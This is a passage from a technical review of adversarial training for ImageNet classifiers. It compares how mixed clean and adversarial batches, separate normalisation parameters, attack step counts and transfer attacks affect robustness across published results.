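| Clean and adversarial | 5 | 78.6 | 41.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean and adversarial | 30 | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| Both, with logit pairing | 10 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 22.4 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
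| Both, with logit pairing | 30 | 73.5 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 27.3 | 23.0 |

The network trained for 30 steps on both clean and adversarial images has the highest accuracy in the 10-step test, but after 2,000 steps it is only about half as accurate as its counterpart trained only on adversarial images. Ranking the networks by the 10-step test alone would therefore have put the wrong one first.

The number of training steps matters much less than it first appears. Reducing it from 30 to 5 lowered accuracy under the longest attack by only 3.3 points when training used adversarial images alone, but eliminated all robustness when training also included clean images. Wang and Zhang found something similar on CIFAR-10, where training only on adversarial images gave 46.2% accuracy under a 100-step attack with two large steps, compared with 47.2% with seven small ones. Training with a multi-step attack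 therefore doesn't always prevent masking, as the third row of the table shows, but a few steps can be enough if the rest of the training is right.

The best evidence that adversarial-only training avoided most of the masking is that accuracy levels off as the attack takes more steps. When the attack went from 500 to 2,000 steps, the network trained this way with 30-step attacks lost 0.4 points, while its mixed-training counterpart lost 5.7. If bumps in the loss were merely delaying the attack, the extra steps should have kept finding new adversarial examples. The plateau isn't proof, because an attack can also get permanently stuck.

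Transferred attacks provide a second check for gradient masking. Xie and colleagues ran the five best attacks from the 2017 competition against their networks with $\epsilon = 32$, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The ResNet-152 without denoising blocks scored 43.1%, compared with 39.2% under the white-box attack at half the perturbation size. The attack using the network's own gradient was therefore stronger, as expected without masking. The denoising defence that won in 2017 scored 0.04% under the same rule.

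This robustness came with lower accuracy on clean photographs. The ResNet-152 classified 62.3% of them correctly, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. Adding denoising blocks raised the 62.3% to 65.3%.

### Why clean images got in the way

Xie and Yuille blamed the shared normalisation statistics, and two results fit their explanation. They gave clean and adversarial images separate normalisation layers, a method from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which used adversarial training to improve accuracy on clean images. A network trained this way on both kinds of image was almost as robust as the one trained only on adversarial images. Group normalisation, which normalises each image separately and needs no batch statistics, also worked, with 39.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack.

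Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, showed that this explanation was incomplete. After standardising each feature, batch normalisation multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned offset, so separate layers duplicate these parameters as well as the statistics. The paper tested the effects of separating the statistics and the learned parameters on a ResNet-50 at $\epsilon = 4/255$. With shared statistics but separate scales and offsets, the network matched the robust accuracy of fully separate layers, at more than 34%. When clean and adversarial images shared everything, robustness had almost vanished by the end of training.

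Group normalisation also failed in these tests unless each kind of image had its own scales and offsets. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed the conflict with the earlier result to the choice of attack. Xie and Yuille had used a targeted attack with random target classes, and an untargeted attack exposed a weakness that the targeted one had missed.

A network trained on both kinds of image therefore seems to need a few parameters that let it treat them differently. In a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, one extra learned input of 768 numbers was enough. The table gives accuracies in percent at $\epsilon = 4/255$, with a 40-step attack.

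| Vision transformer | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.64 | 0 |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both kinds, all parameters shared | 82.37 | 0 |
| Both kinds, in clean mode | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds, in robust mode | 77.69 | 49.87 |

The last two rows are the same network with different settings of the 768 numbers. A defender can't get the better figure from each row without knowing beforehand which images someone has altered. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) raises this objection to the earlier methods with separate normalisation layers. Its method uses separate layers only during training, and classifies every test image with the layers that processed adversarial images.

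Retraining only the normalisation layers can improve an adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images, but it doesn't make an ordinary network robust. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained these layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead retrained the normalisation layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, its accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 0%. For robustness, the filters themselves also have to be trained on adversarial images.

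### What this implies for the 2016 recipe

Kurakin and colleagues recommended training on batches that mix clean and adversarial images, with one set of normalisation parameters for both. This now looks like a poor choice for iterative training at $\epsilon = 16$, and it may help explain why the 2016 attempt at such training failed. When Xie and Yuille trained with a 20-step attack, mixed batches gave 13.6% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack, compared with 38.2% for adversarial images alone.

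They can't be the whole explanation, though. Xie and Yuille's mixed networks kept about 78% accuracy on clean images, whereas the 2016 attempt reduced clean accuracy significantly.

Separate parameters would probably not have fixed the one-step training either. Rebuffi and colleagues tried two one-step methods, FGSM with a random start and N-FGSM, on the vision transformer with separate inputs, and both gave 0.00% accuracy under attack. Two training steps gave 49.87% and five gave 50.27%, so nearly all the benefit came from the second step. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect catastrophic overfitting. The one-step networks in *Fast is better than free* avoided it at the same $\epsilon$, but they were ResNet-50s trained without clean images in the loss.

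### Perturbations that transfer better

One-step training made perturbations from the 2016 model transfer poorly to other models, but multi-step training seems to have the opposite effect. Kannan and colleagues ran a black-box attack on an ensemble-trained model using perturbations from a network trained with logit pairing. They suggested that this network's multi-step training made the perturbations transfer better, but did not isolate the effect of that training from other differences.

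Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made the comparison on a larger scale, using adversarially trained and ordinary versions of 36 architectures. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with 2,000 photographs and $\epsilon = 16$. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a more effective attack.

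| Source of the perturbations | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Adversarially trained sources were more effective by 35 points against other adversarially trained networks, but by only 6 against ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts works on many of these networks. Their evidence is a handful of pictures showing which pixels influenced each network.

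Awad and colleagues trained with the method from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) instead of ordinary PGD. The method processes each batch several times in a row, and each pass uses one backpropagation to update both the parameters and the perturbation. The perturbation therefore builds up over several steps while the network is changing. This takes much less compute than PGD training, and the 2019 paper reports training an ImageNet network in about two days on four P100 cards. Awad and colleagues processed each batch four times, with steps of 0.6 and an $\epsilon$ of only 2.

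So their targets had trained on perturbations an eighth as large as those in the transfer test. Under a 20-step white-box attack at $\epsilon = 4$, the 36 networks had between 5.5% and 19.0% accuracy. This makes it less surprising that a good transfer attack with four times that limit reduced such networks to 13% accuracy. It is better to compare sources, because the targets and limit are the same within each column of the table.

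The comparison with the 2016 model also changes both the source model and the attack. Tramèr and colleagues measured transfer with one-step attacks, while Awad and colleagues used a momentum attack that adds up gradients at 20 brightness levels, from a black image to the full photograph. Most of those gradients come from points far from the photograph, so a bump in the loss right next to it would have little influence. Awad and colleagues' result fits the view that multi-step training leaves a network's gradient useful to attackers, but it does not show how well the same attack would work with the 2016 model as its source.

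### Robustness at 4/255

Most recent work on ImageNet uses a perturbation limit of $4/255$. In 2022, Rebuffi and colleagues set a record at that limit with a vision transformer trained only on adversarial images made with two attack steps. It had 76.88% accuracy on clean images and 54.15% under AutoAttack combined with a further attack that tries many target classes; the previous record was 47.60%. Accuracy was only two points lower under the combined attack than under 40-step PGD, so there was little sign of masking.

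By 2024, the leading ImageNet model on the RobustBench ranking had reached 59.6% at the same limit, according to Boytsov and colleagues. The record had been rising quickly, so newer models may well have passed it.

The 2016 model had 7.5% accuracy at $\epsilon = 4$ under an iterative attack of only five steps, so the improvement at this perturbation size is large and real. But $4/255$ is a quarter of the limit in the early papers, and accuracy can fall quickly when perturbations exceed the size used in training. One of the most robust networks from Awad and colleagues, trained with $\epsilon = 2$, fell from 39.7% accuracy at $\epsilon = 2$ to 19.0% at $\epsilon = 4$ and 12.5% at $\epsilon = 5$.

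Xie and Yuille's highest white-box accuracy at $\epsilon = 16$ is 46.7%, for a 638-layer ResNet under a 2,000-step attack. This is close to the recent records but comes from an easier test, in which the attacks had to aim for a random class. The choice of target can also change how defences rank. Wang and Zhang trained an ImageNet network on eight graphics cards and report that it beat the feature-denoising network under non-targeted attacks but lost to it under randomly targeted ones. Perturbation size matters as well, since a network with 59.6% accuracy at $4/255$ would score no higher than that at $16/255$ under the same kind of attack.
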